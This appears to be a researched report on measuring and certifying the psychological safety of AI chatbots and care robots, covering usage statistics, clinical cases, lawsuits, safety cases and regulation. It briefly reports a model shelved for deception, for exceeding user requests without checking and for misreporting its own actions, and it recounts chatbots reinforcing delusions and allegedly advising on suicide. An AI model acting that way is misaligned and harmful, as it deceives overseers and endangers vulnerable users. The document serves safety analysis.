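OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is the source of the estimate that 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning. It also covers psychosis and emotional attachment. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives the number of people for the first two rows below, and the same multiplication gives the third.

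| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so adding the rows together would overstate the number of people. In the suicide figures, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

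OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that a detector for rare conditions has to tolerate false alarms. The arithmetic shows how much this could matter. If a share π of users is really in danger, and the detector catches a share s of them and wrongly flags a share f of everyone else, the share it flags is

flagged = sπ + f(1 − π)

Suppose that 0.10% of users are in danger, and that the detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of the rest. It would then flag 0.15% of all users, the same as OpenAI's figure, but nearly half of the people flagged would not be in danger. OpenAI's estimates don't include the share of true cases its detector catches or the share of other users it wrongly flags, so the true number could be well above or below 1.2 million.

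A weekly figure doesn't give a yearly one either. The total for a year would be 1.2 million if the same people showed signs every week, and about 62 million if they were different people each week. The company could work out from its own logs which total is closer. The difference matters for planning support, because a small group in lasting distress needs different help from a large group having a bad week.

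Logs are probably weakest at showing dependence. OpenAI looks for signs that a user is exclusively attached to the model at the expense of relationships, health or obligations, but a widower who turns down four dinner invitations without mentioning them to the model leaves no such sign.

Anthropic has also published figures, for its chatbot Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used an automated classifier on about 1.5 million conversations and found a severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a far-fetched belief, in roughly one in 1,300. That rate isn't comparable with OpenAI's 0.07%, which is the share of people who show symptoms, whatever the chatbot replied. To compare companies, a certifier would have to make them count the same thing.

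Logs are better for tracking a chatbot's replies. OpenAI estimated from real conversations that its October 2025 update reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%, which supports the company's test results. But OpenAI did not report the rates themselves. A 65% reduction could take the rate from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. If each of the 1.2 million people received one important reply a week, the difference between 7% and 0.7% would be about 76,000 unsatisfactory replies a week.

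Graders also introduce error. Clinicians working with OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, so a rate of a few per cent depends heavily on who grades the replies.

### What clinicians see

A psychiatrist can learn what a log leaves out, such as the patient's history, medication and sleep. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her chat logs showed the chatbot encouraging the belief. She was also taking prescribed stimulants and had slept very little, and either can contribute to psychosis. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication.

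Doctors who suspect that a drug has caused a reaction check whether the reaction stops when the patient stops taking the drug and returns when they start again. This patient relapsed three months later, but she had stopped the antipsychotics, resumed the stimulants and continued to use chatbots heavily, so it is unclear which of these was responsible. The case still shows that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion in someone with no earlier psychosis, which the experiments on puzzles and the mathematical models of belief could not show.

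Case reports don't show how often harm occurs, because doctors write up the striking cases. Searching the records of every patient in a health service comes closer. For *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness* (2026), Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of about 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 whose notes described chatbot use with potentially harmful consequences, most often worsening delusions.

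That is about seven patients in 10,000, but it is not the risk to a patient who uses chatbots. Many of the 54,000 may never have used one, which would make the figure too low for those who had. Clinicians also recorded chatbot use only if they asked about it or the patient brought it up. On the other hand, some of the 38 might have deteriorated anyway. Asking about chatbots routinely at psychiatric admission would take little effort and would remove one of these uncertainties.

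### Court cases

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT advised him on methods and offered to help draft a note. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court grouped the Raine case with 11 others and paused them all until a trial judge took over (*Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping, and Adam's father opposed it.

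By August the coordinated cases also named Microsoft as a defendant, and Judge Ethan Schulman had approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) described families who were still finding out in November whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

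By early September, OpenAI faced over 50 consumer-harm and wrongful-death suits (Harrison Dupré, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, 2026). Thirty of them concerned a single school shooting, so the number of suits is a poor measure of the number of incidents. More suits followed in mid-October, when eight US states and five sets of private plaintiffs sued within two days (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). One of the private suits, which the legal organisation Tech Justice Law (2026) announced, concerns the death of a 15-year-old.

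The states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe. A state could conceivably show that OpenAI lacked evidence for these claims without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The question of evidence may be more relevant to a certifier, since a certificate is also a claim about safety and needs evidence from the start.

The plaintiffs in the coordinated cases come close to writing a hazard analysis. In their petition, they blame humanlike mannerisms, flattery, round-the-clock availability, a memory that accumulates intimate details and a design that keeps conversations going. An analyst using STPA on the widower's companion could have listed most of these features before release. These are allegations that lawyers chose to support a claim of defective design, but they show that the slow harms can be described in terms of features a maker controls.

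The cases against Character.AI have gone further, but have not produced a finding. Megan Garcia sued the company in 2024, alleging that its platform was responsible for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Early in 2026 the company agreed to settle her case and four others, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). A settlement does not decide the question of cause.

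Character.AI then filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). The bankruptcy does not prove that the lawsuits were justified. They may not even have been its main cause, since Character.AI also competed with much larger companies.

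*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform, with a bid of over $32 million. Disney is to pay $20 million for other assets, including a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. As of early December, both deals still need the court's approval, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December. Adult users' accounts and chat histories will move to the new owner, but the accounts and data of users under 18 will not.

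The excluded accounts include those of the age group at the centre of the lawsuits. Keeping children's data from a buyer protects their privacy, but someone still has to preserve the records that could help an accident investigator explain an injury. A certification scheme could require a company to leave its incident records with an independent body if it closes or is sold.

Court cases are nevertheless the best public source on some matters. Lawyers can demand internal documents that no researcher would see, and a trial can examine one person's conversations alongside the rest of their life. But court cases are slow. The plaintiffs said in their petition that their cases involved the same version of the same product, and OpenAI has since released several generations of models, so a verdict might explain what went wrong with a chatbot that is no longer available.

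### How many tragedies would happen anyway

With 800 million weekly users, many people would use ChatGPT shortly before a tragedy even if it had no effect on anyone. The World Health Organization's estimates put the suicide rate at about nine deaths a year per 100,000 people. If ChatGPT's users died at that average rate, the number of deaths among them would be

800,000,000 × 9/100,000 = 72,000 a year

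or about 1,400 a week. Users differ from the world's population in age, country and health, so the real number could be quite different. But it would certainly be far larger than the number of lawsuits. A few dozen deaths after conversations with ChatGPT therefore can't show, as a count, that it raises the suicide rate.

The same calculation gives no reassurance either. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 1%, there would be 720 more deaths a year, but they would be spread over many countries and no one would notice them in national statistics. A service could also prevent some deaths and cause others, leaving the total unchanged. The people in Ajmani and colleagues' survey who sought care or talked to someone after using AI in a crisis would not appear in lawsuits.

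Courts have to decide about one person, which makes the statistics look different again. If use of a chatbot multiplies the risk of a harm by R, the share of harmed users who would have avoided the harm without it is

(R − 1)/R

For R = 1.1, this is one in eleven. Chatbots would then cause about 7,200 deaths a year on top of the 72,000, but a death picked at random would still be much more likely to have happened without the chatbot. The odds would be even only if use doubled the risk. The formula assumes that the chatbot prevents no deaths and doesn't merely hasten deaths that would have come later. A family therefore needs evidence from the conversation itself, such as messages in which the chatbot encouraged a plan or discouraged the user from telling anyone. A regulator deciding whether to restrict a product used by hundreds of millions of people would have reason to act at a much smaller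 R than a court would need.

### Comparisons that could separate cause from coincidence

Lonely and distressed people may be more likely to use a chatbot, so comparing users with non-users could mislead. Researchers could instead compare each person's use at different times. If the widower used the chatbot much more in the week before a crisis than in ordinary weeks, his age, history and personality can't explain the difference, because they stayed the same. But he may have talked to it more that week because he already felt worse.

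The randomised trials avoid this problem but were too small and short to detect rare harm. Companies could run much larger trials by choosing at random who gets each update first. Suppose ten million people receive a new version three months before another ten million. At the average rate, about 225 people in each group would die by suicide during that time, and chance alone could easily make the two counts differ by 40. The comparison would probably detect a rise of 30% but miss one of 10%. It would also require linking accounts to death records, which few users would expect and many would refuse.

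Signs of distress are much more common than deaths. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, the detector would flag about 15,000 people in each group every week, enough to detect a change of a few per cent. But the update might change how people write to the chatbot. If a colder model made users stop confiding in it, the number of flagged conversations would fall even if users were just as distressed as before.

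Chatbot replies are partly random, so two people who send similar messages may get a good reply and a bad one by luck. A company could rerun each stored conversation many times to estimate how likely a bad reply had been, then compare what happened to people who faced the same odds but got different replies. It would be studying replies it had already sent, so nobody would have to design a dangerous chatbot. The company would need to have kept the old model and everything the app had fed into it, which is another reason to have a proper recorder.

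### Who has to report harm

All of these methods depend on someone learning that harm has occurred. For machines and medical devices, the law often requires a particular party to report it.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workplace safety rules | Employer | Workers' deaths; admissions to hospital, amputations and lost eyes | 8 hours; 24 hours |
| US medical device rules | Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | Usually 30 days |
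| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturer | Deaths and serious deterioration in health | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death |
| EU General Product Safety Regulation | Manufacturer | Accidents in which a product causes death or serious harm to health | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | Serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death |
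| EU AI Act, most capable general models | Provider | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| California's companion chatbot law | Operator | Number of referrals to crisis services | Yearly, from July 2027 |

These rules also leave gaps for robots. If a lifting robot in an American care home breaks a care worker's arm and the worker is admitted to hospital, the employer must report the injury within a day. That workplace rule doesn't cover the same injury to a resident, and whether another rule does depends partly on whether the robot counts as a medical device.

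Fewer of these reporting duties cover the widower's chatbot. It isn't a medical device, because its maker sells it as a companion for adults, though the same software sold as a treatment for depression might be one. An ordinary companion app is also unlikely to count as high-risk under the AI Act. The reporting duty for general models covers only the most capable ones, so a death after conversations with a leading model might be reportable to the European Commission's AI Office, while a death after the same conversations with a small, cheap model might not. A capability threshold makes little sense for psychological harm.

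California's law covers companion chatbots by name, but a count of crisis referrals measures how often the safeguard fired. A rising number could mean more users in crisis, a better detector or more false alarms. The count leaves out every crisis the detector missed, and an accident investigator would most want to know about those.

If the device rules were extended to chatbots and companies had to report every suicide by a recent user, the regulator could receive 1,400 reports a week about ChatGPT alone, perhaps most of them about deaths unrelated to the chatbot. A better rule would require a report only when there was both a serious outcome and evidence of a problem in the log, such as a harmful reply, a missed hint or a safeguard that failed to activate. Companies could also report near misses in bulk, without names, as hospitals do with minor incidents.

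The company would still have to find out about the outcome. A robot maker usually hears about an injury because the robot is in the room and somebody complains. If the widower dies, his account goes inactive, which looks the same to the company as a customer losing interest. Someone would have to tell the company, most likely his sister, and she may not know that he talked to the app.

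## Safety cases, release decisions and model updates

Hazard analyses, trials, tests and incident records each give only part of the evidence about a product's safety. Before release, someone has to put them together and decide whether the product is safe enough. In many industries, engineers set out that reasoning in a safety case, a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the first safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

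### Requirements and arguments

ISO 13482 mostly specifies what makers must do, rather than requiring them to show that what they did is enough. For example, it requires charging plugs that prevent accidental contact with live parts, and an assessor can check the plugs without asking why the maker thinks the robot is safe. But the standard also accepts other measures if they reduce the risk at least as much, so a maker who uses them has to argue that they do.

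A standard might require chatbots to give a helpline number whenever a user mentions suicide. Compliance is easy to check, but the widower's cheerful remark about his dog would never trigger the rule. If the standard instead required the company to argue that its chatbot responds safely to people at risk, the argument would be incomplete if it didn't cover remarks like his, even though no rule mentions them.

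The parts of a safety case are easiest to see in the test of the coffee robot's protective stop.

- **Claim:** a statement that is either true or false, such as "the robot stops at least 50 cm from a person standing still".
- **Evidence:** facts that bear on the claim, here the measured gaps of 62, 58 and 61 cm.
- **Argument:** the reason the evidence supports the claim, for example that the runs covered the worst combination of speed, load and floor.
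- **Assumption:** something the argument needs but the case does not prove, such as that residents' floors are no more slippery than the laboratory's.
- **Rebuttal:** a reason to doubt the case, which safety engineers call a defeater.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a video of the robot stopping 10 cm from someone's leg. An undercutting defeater removes support for the claim without showing that it is false. If the laser meter was faulty, the robot may still stop in time, but the three measurements are no longer evidence that it does.

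### How UL 4600 uses a safety case

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) published UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, in April 2020. Its lead technical contributor, Phil Koopman, told Mobility Engineering that "we're standardizing the safety case" rather than the product (*Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*). Most of the standard's 281 pages are prompts, graded from mandatory to recommended, that the company must consider when it writes its safety case. They include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads lying on a freshly paved black road.

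UL's *Intent and key principles* explains that the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. But a company that claims its vehicle perceives its surroundings well enough must report at least how often the vehicle misses real objects and how often it detects objects that aren't there, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which examined a draft of the standard. The same minimum would suit a crisis detector, whose developer would report how often it misses real crises and how often it raises false alarms.

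UL 4600 also ties the safety case to what happens on the road. The company attaches a measurable indicator to a claim, and a bad reading means the claim may no longer hold. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) separates lagging indicators, such as crashes, from leading ones, such as a fail-safe that activates unexpectedly. The standard does not let companies rely on lagging indicators alone, as a chatbot company would if it waited for lawsuits. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) suggests an earlier indicator, the number of conversations per year in which an AI encourages suicidal thoughts or fails to discourage them.

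The freedom UL 4600 gives companies has a drawback. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that under the standard, a vehicle is safe when its remaining risk is acceptable as defined by the safety case, which the company writes. An independent assessor must sign off, but the assessor may be a company employee, and the company earns no certificate and need not announce the result.

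A law could set the missing level of acceptable risk. UL Standards & Engagement describes a bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, that would require makers of driverless trucks to present a safety case showing that their trucks are at least as safe as ordinary ones. Koopman and Widen warn that a comparable baseline for human drivers is hard to establish. An average can also hide who bears the risk. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents with robotaxis, 11 of them in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district.

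### A sketch of a case about suicide risk

A developer that wants to claim its assistant does not raise suicide risk needs to limit the claim before anyone can assess it. For example, it could claim that over one year, this version of the assistant does not increase the rate of suicide attempts among its adult users, compared with having no assistant.

If the assistant misses the widower's remark about the dog, that alone doesn't raise his risk, because nobody would have read the remark without the assistant. The assistant does raise his risk if he would otherwise have told his sister and she would have asked what was wrong. The developer therefore needs evidence about whom the assistant replaces, as well as how it replies.

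| Branch of the argument | Main support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant rarely encourages suicide or explains methods | Tests with simulated users; audits of real conversations | Some evidence |
| Users don't confide in it instead of someone who would have helped | A survey with no comparison group | Assumption |
| Long use doesn't make users more suicidal | Trials of up to four weeks, not aimed at people in crisis | Evidence for a month, assumption after that |
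| It behaves with real users as it does in tests | Replayed logs, in which replies got worse as the history grew | Evidence against |
| The version in use is the version tested | The developer's records | Checkable, until the next update |

The first branch has the strongest support. In Bentley and colleagues' simulated conversations, chatbots hardly ever gave information about suicide methods. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) adds an audit of 20,000 real conversations with Ash, an AI built for mental health support, in which people often talked about risk in indirect and idiosyncratic ways. Real conversations are better evidence than simulated ones, but we can't assume that a general assistant would perform like a specialised product, and a record of replies doesn't show what happened to the users.

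The second branch is the weakest. A quarter of the people in Ajmani and colleagues' survey had turned to AI in a crisis because they didn't want to burden another person. Without it, some might have told nobody, while others might eventually have called a friend. A withdrawal trial like Zhao and colleagues' could help distinguish these cases if it recorded whom people confided in, though it would have to exclude anyone in immediate danger.

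Because the argument needs all five branches, doubts add up. If a reviewer is 90% confident in each, and the doubts are independent, confidence in the whole is

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

and it could be as low as 50% if the doubts never overlap. Nobody should be 90% confident in the second and fourth branches today, so the case fails. That does not mean the assistant raises suicide risk, only that the developer can't yet show that it doesn't.

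*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) collected 18 documented cases in which, by its account, chatbots contributed to severe psychological harm, including three suicides. These cases would rebut a claim that chatbots never contribute to a suicide, but not the comparative claim, which would still be true of an assistant that caused 90 attempts and prevented 100. The possibility that a model recognises tests is an undercutting defeater, because it removes the support for the first branch without showing that the branch is false.

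Few people would accept the 90 attempts just because the total fell. The developer should therefore add a claim that no identifiable group, such as users with psychosis, fares worse with the assistant than without it. Trials have produced almost no evidence for that claim.

### Published safety cases for AI

No complete safety case for a mental health chatbot seems to be public. The nearest documents are tests and checklists. *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) covers harms such as emotional invalidation and inappropriate reassurance, but cautions that following its guidelines does not by itself justify such a chatbot or show that it works. Belli and colleagues' test, VERA-MH, deliberately covers only one clinical problem, suicidal thoughts. Either could supply evidence for one branch of a safety case.

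Most work on safety cases for language models concerns catastrophes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that one influential framework counts a harm as catastrophic only if it involves billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. That definition leaves out the psychological harm that flattery can do. The paper also objects that these safety cases mostly argue from tests on a finished model. It argues that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because planes don't crash in tests. Under that principle, a safety case for a companion app would have to explain why the company gave it a memory and late-night notifications.

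*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers reusable templates and tries them on a system that evaluates government tenders. It observes that AI often replaces people or software that nobody certified, so developers argue that the AI is "no worse than baseline". The claim about suicide risk has this form. It is reasonable only if someone has measured the baseline, and no one has measured how suicide attempts among similar people would change over time without chatbots.

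A safety case also needs a rule for unresolved objections. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) works through a case about cyber attacks that includes the claim that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day. The developer must defeat an objection to that claim, reduce the problem or openly accept it as a residual doubt. The case fails if a significant doubt remains. Under this rule, the finding that replies get worse in long conversations would block the safety case on suicide until the developer fixed the problem or limited how much history the model receives.

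### The bias of whoever writes the case

A company that writes a safety case usually wants to release the product, so it might cite the widower's nightly visits and high ratings as evidence without asking about the dinner invitations he declined.

In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave later reviewed the aircraft's safety case and called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025). The safety case had missed the key dangers, and he called it essentially a paperwork exercise.

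Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, has made the best-known general criticism of safety cases, beginning with *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argues that people asked to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. A summary of the objections in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes* adds that reviewers have the same bias. In a 2014 post to that thread, Leveson maintained that following a required process avoids the problem, because the company doesn't choose what to tell the regulator.

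That remedy works best where past accidents show what the process should require. Chatbots have little such history, and a process still leaves the company choices, such as which losses to list in STPA. But the criticism itself seems right, and advocates of safety cases accept much of it. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the risk of confirmation bias a credible objection. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

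The usual safeguard is to have independent reviewers challenge the safety case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) considers competent outside reviewers a good defence but notes that they tend to arrive when the case is nearly finished. It therefore asks the people building the case to search at every step for defeaters, which are reasons the case might be wrong. It also asks them to consider a counter-case, a full argument that the main claim is false. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a form for recording each objection, the part of the case it attacks and its source, so that a reviewer can tell an observed failure from a hypothetical one.

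A chatbot company could commission a counter-case cheaply. Its author should have the same access to logs as the team defending the product, and a bonus that doesn't depend on the release date. To argue against the claim about suicide risk, the author could start from the two weakest rows of the table and would probably finish a persuasive draft within days.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

No safety case removes all risk, so someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO 13482 requires the manufacturer to prove that it is. British safety law uses the principle "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company may stop reducing a risk only when further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. One run of VERA-MH, a chatbot test, costs about $220, so few such tests would be expensive enough to skip on those grounds.

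Under ISO's guidance, neither the robot nor a user who uses it as intended is responsible for what the robot decides by itself, so the manufacturer keeps full responsibility. The manufacturer must judge which decisions the robot can make alone without unacceptable risk. ISO expects to expand the relevant clause as robots make more complex decisions. Greater autonomy is a poor reason to shift responsibility to the user, because although it makes the robot's behaviour harder for the manufacturer to foresee, the user can foresee it even less.

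The phrase "as intended" is difficult to apply to a chatbot. If the terms of service say the app is no substitute for therapy, a company could argue that the widower used it wrongly on the night he hinted at suicide. Under ISO 13482, a robot maker could not rely on that argument alone, because the standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.

AI developers apply frameworks that they wrote themselves. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The April 2025 version, as AiNews quotes it, allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A robot maker could not prove its own robot's risk acceptable by showing that a competitor's robot is more dangerous.

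Companies with similar information can also decide differently. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some work on its Astra model over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were solid enough for it to continue.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and psychological harm

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on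 staying within the authorised scope of a task and the other on reporting its own actions.

The decision is good evidence that a developer's own tests can stop a finished, commercially valuable product. OpenAI had also begun to apply such tests earlier. Its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use, which partly answers the complaint that AI safety cases cover only deployment. But the same company chose the tests, set the passing standard and judged the result. A comparison with the previous model also can't show that the previous model was safe enough.

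Neither evaluation measured psychological harm. Mental health has influenced at least one other release decision, though for a feature rather than a model. In March 2026 OpenAI indefinitely postponed an erotic mode for ChatGPT, partly because advisers had warned that it could become a "suicide coach" and because age checks made too many errors, according to The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026).

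It is unclear whether any developer has a stated release criterion for psychological harm. OpenAI tests its models for unsafe replies about self-harm and emotional reliance before release, but a standard for judging each reply is not enough to decide whether to release a model. The developer also has to set the share of failing replies that would stop the launch.

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit new laws. TensorFeed lists harmful manipulation among the framework's four areas of risk. However, the framework defines systemic risk as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Suicides mostly happen one at a time, so even hundreds of extra deaths a year among a chatbot's users would not come close to that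 threshold.

### When the model changes

A safety case describes one version of a product, so an update can leave the safety case out of date. ISO's guidance on robots calls for a new risk assessment when someone alters the software beyond the maker's stated limits of use, for example by giving a household robot a medical task.

This rule covers a new use more clearly than a new model. If a company replaces the model behind the widower's companion, the use stays the same, but every reply may change. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications depend on models that another firm maintains and may update without notice, so nobody can assume that the assessed configuration will stay the same. If the model's developer makes the change, ISO would make it responsible for the new assessment, even though it knows nothing about the widower. A contract could close this gap by guaranteeing the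 app company a fixed version for some months and notice before that version is withdrawn.

Permanently freezing a model would preserve the evidence for its safety, but also every fault that the tests missed. Changing it freely makes that evidence out of date and can hurt people who are attached to the model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a companion, and some of them missed the agreeableness that had made GPT-4o risky. Within days, the company restored the old model for paying subscribers.

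The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a middle course for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance for devices that use AI in December 2024. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. A plan has three parts, which a companion app could adopt as follows.

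1. **Description of modifications.** The company lists the changes it expects to make, such as retraining the crisis detector or moving to a newer model. Simulated romance and access for minors are not on the list, so either would need a new assessment.
2. **Modification protocol.** For each change, the company states in advance which data it will use, which tests it will run, what result counts as a pass and how it will introduce the update. It might require that the new version miss no more crises than the old one and that its warmth stay within a set range.
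3. **Impact assessment.** The company weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. A cooler manner might reduce dependence in new users and distress existing ones, so the plan might keep both versions available for a few weeks.

The protocol should compare each version with the one originally assessed. If a rule let each update miss one percentage point more crises than the version before it, ten updates could raise the miss rate from 5% to 15% without breaking the rule. Small declines are also hard to detect. A tester would need about 6,400 independent crises for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 6%, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, though fewer if both versions faced the same crises. By comparison, VERA-MH has 180 conversations with characters at risk.

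Change control plans have no track record with companion apps. As of May 2026 the FDA had not approved any AI chatbot to diagnose, treat or cure a mental health disorder, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, and an app sold for companionship isn't a medical device. A change control plan also has to start from a version that someone has already found acceptable, and no one outside the company has made that judgement about the widower's app.

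## Who certifies: independent assessment and the law

Nobody outside the company has to approve most care robots either. A robot sold in the European Union carries a CE mark, which usually means that the maker has declared its own product lawful. The maker still judges the robot against requirements that somebody else wrote, and it must keep the evidence ready for inspectors. Chatbot companies had almost no such requirements until 2026, and the new ones mostly protect children, so they do little for the widower.

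### What a robot certificate attests

Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a maker or an outside body shows that a product meets a standard or a law. For machines in the EU, a 2006 directive governs it until 20 January 2027, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces it. The regulation has four procedures:

- **Internal production control.** The maker assesses the machine itself and takes responsibility for the result.
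- **Type-examination.** An outside body examines the design, and the maker then ensures that every unit matches it.
- **Full quality assurance.** An outside body approves the maker's quality system and keeps checking it.
- **Unit verification.** An outside body examines each individual machine.

The regulation lists the products that need more than the manufacturer's own declaration, and care robots are not on the list. The list does include logic units for safety functions and devices that detect people, and a care robot may contain both. A company that sells such parts may still assess them itself, only if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

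A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies adopt at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities start by assuming it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European version of ISO 13482 had this status under the 2006 directive. A maker can comply another way, but must then show that its own solution meets the requirements.

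The presumption covers only what the standard covers. If a robot follows a standard that doesn't cover emotional dependence, the maker gains no presumption about dependence. The British edition of ISO 13482 also warns that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

Many makers pay for an outside certificate that the law doesn't require, often because a hospital or care home wants one before buying. A testing company such as TÜV Rheinland typically reviews the risk assessment, the circuit diagrams and the calculations behind the safety functions, then tests things like electrical safety, stability and stopping. The certificate means that an outsider checked a particular design against a particular standard and found the maker's evidence adequate. It doesn't show how often robots of that design hurt people, which nobody has measured.

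### Self-evolving safety functions

From January 2027, third-party assessment becomes compulsory for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It also becomes compulsory for machines with such systems built in, though the third party assesses only the system. These are two of the six categories that require third-party assessment, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*. The other four cover more conventional machinery, such as vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated tools.

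The robot that brings the resident her coffee might use a neural network to recognise people and slow its arm. If the network keeps learning in her home, an outside body has to assess it. If training ended before the robot left the factory, it is unclear whether outside assessment is required, because the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025) points out that the vast majority of deployed AI systems are of this second kind. The rule therefore affects few products if it covers only systems that keep learning, but nearly every robot that relies on learned vision to protect people if it also covers systems whose training has ended. The wording seems to favour the narrower reading, since it refers to the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour and to a learning phase during which operators might change its settings.

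The Commission can add products to the compulsory list, using criteria that are also relevant to chatbots. It must consider how many people a product might harm, how often and how long they are exposed, whether the harm is reversible and whether they can avoid it. A product with a serious inherent risk goes on the list if, for example, no harmonised standards exist or the methods for assessing its risk are uncertain. A companion chatbot isn't machinery because it has no moving parts, but under the same criteria it would be a strong candidate because of its users' exposure, the lack of standards and the uncertain methods for assessing its risk. It is doubtful, though, whether severe harm would be probable enough.

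The regulation requires makers to eliminate or minimise the psychological stress that operators face, and the 2006 directive already had a similar rule. The regulation adds that, where relevant, a machine with some autonomy should respond to people appropriately, in words or gestures, and explain what it is about to do. A separate provision covers "psychological stress that may be caused by the interaction with the machinery", but it belongs to the rules on moving parts, so it fits a resident's fear of a robot's arm better than excessive attachment to the robot.

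A robot with self-evolving behaviour must also be able to record how its safety software reached its decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. A log of safety software versions must cover five years. Authorities can demand these records to check conformity. An investigator of the widower's case would want similar records. These requirements become legally binding for robots in January, and an equivalent duty for chatbots would need no new science.

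### What the certificate leaves out

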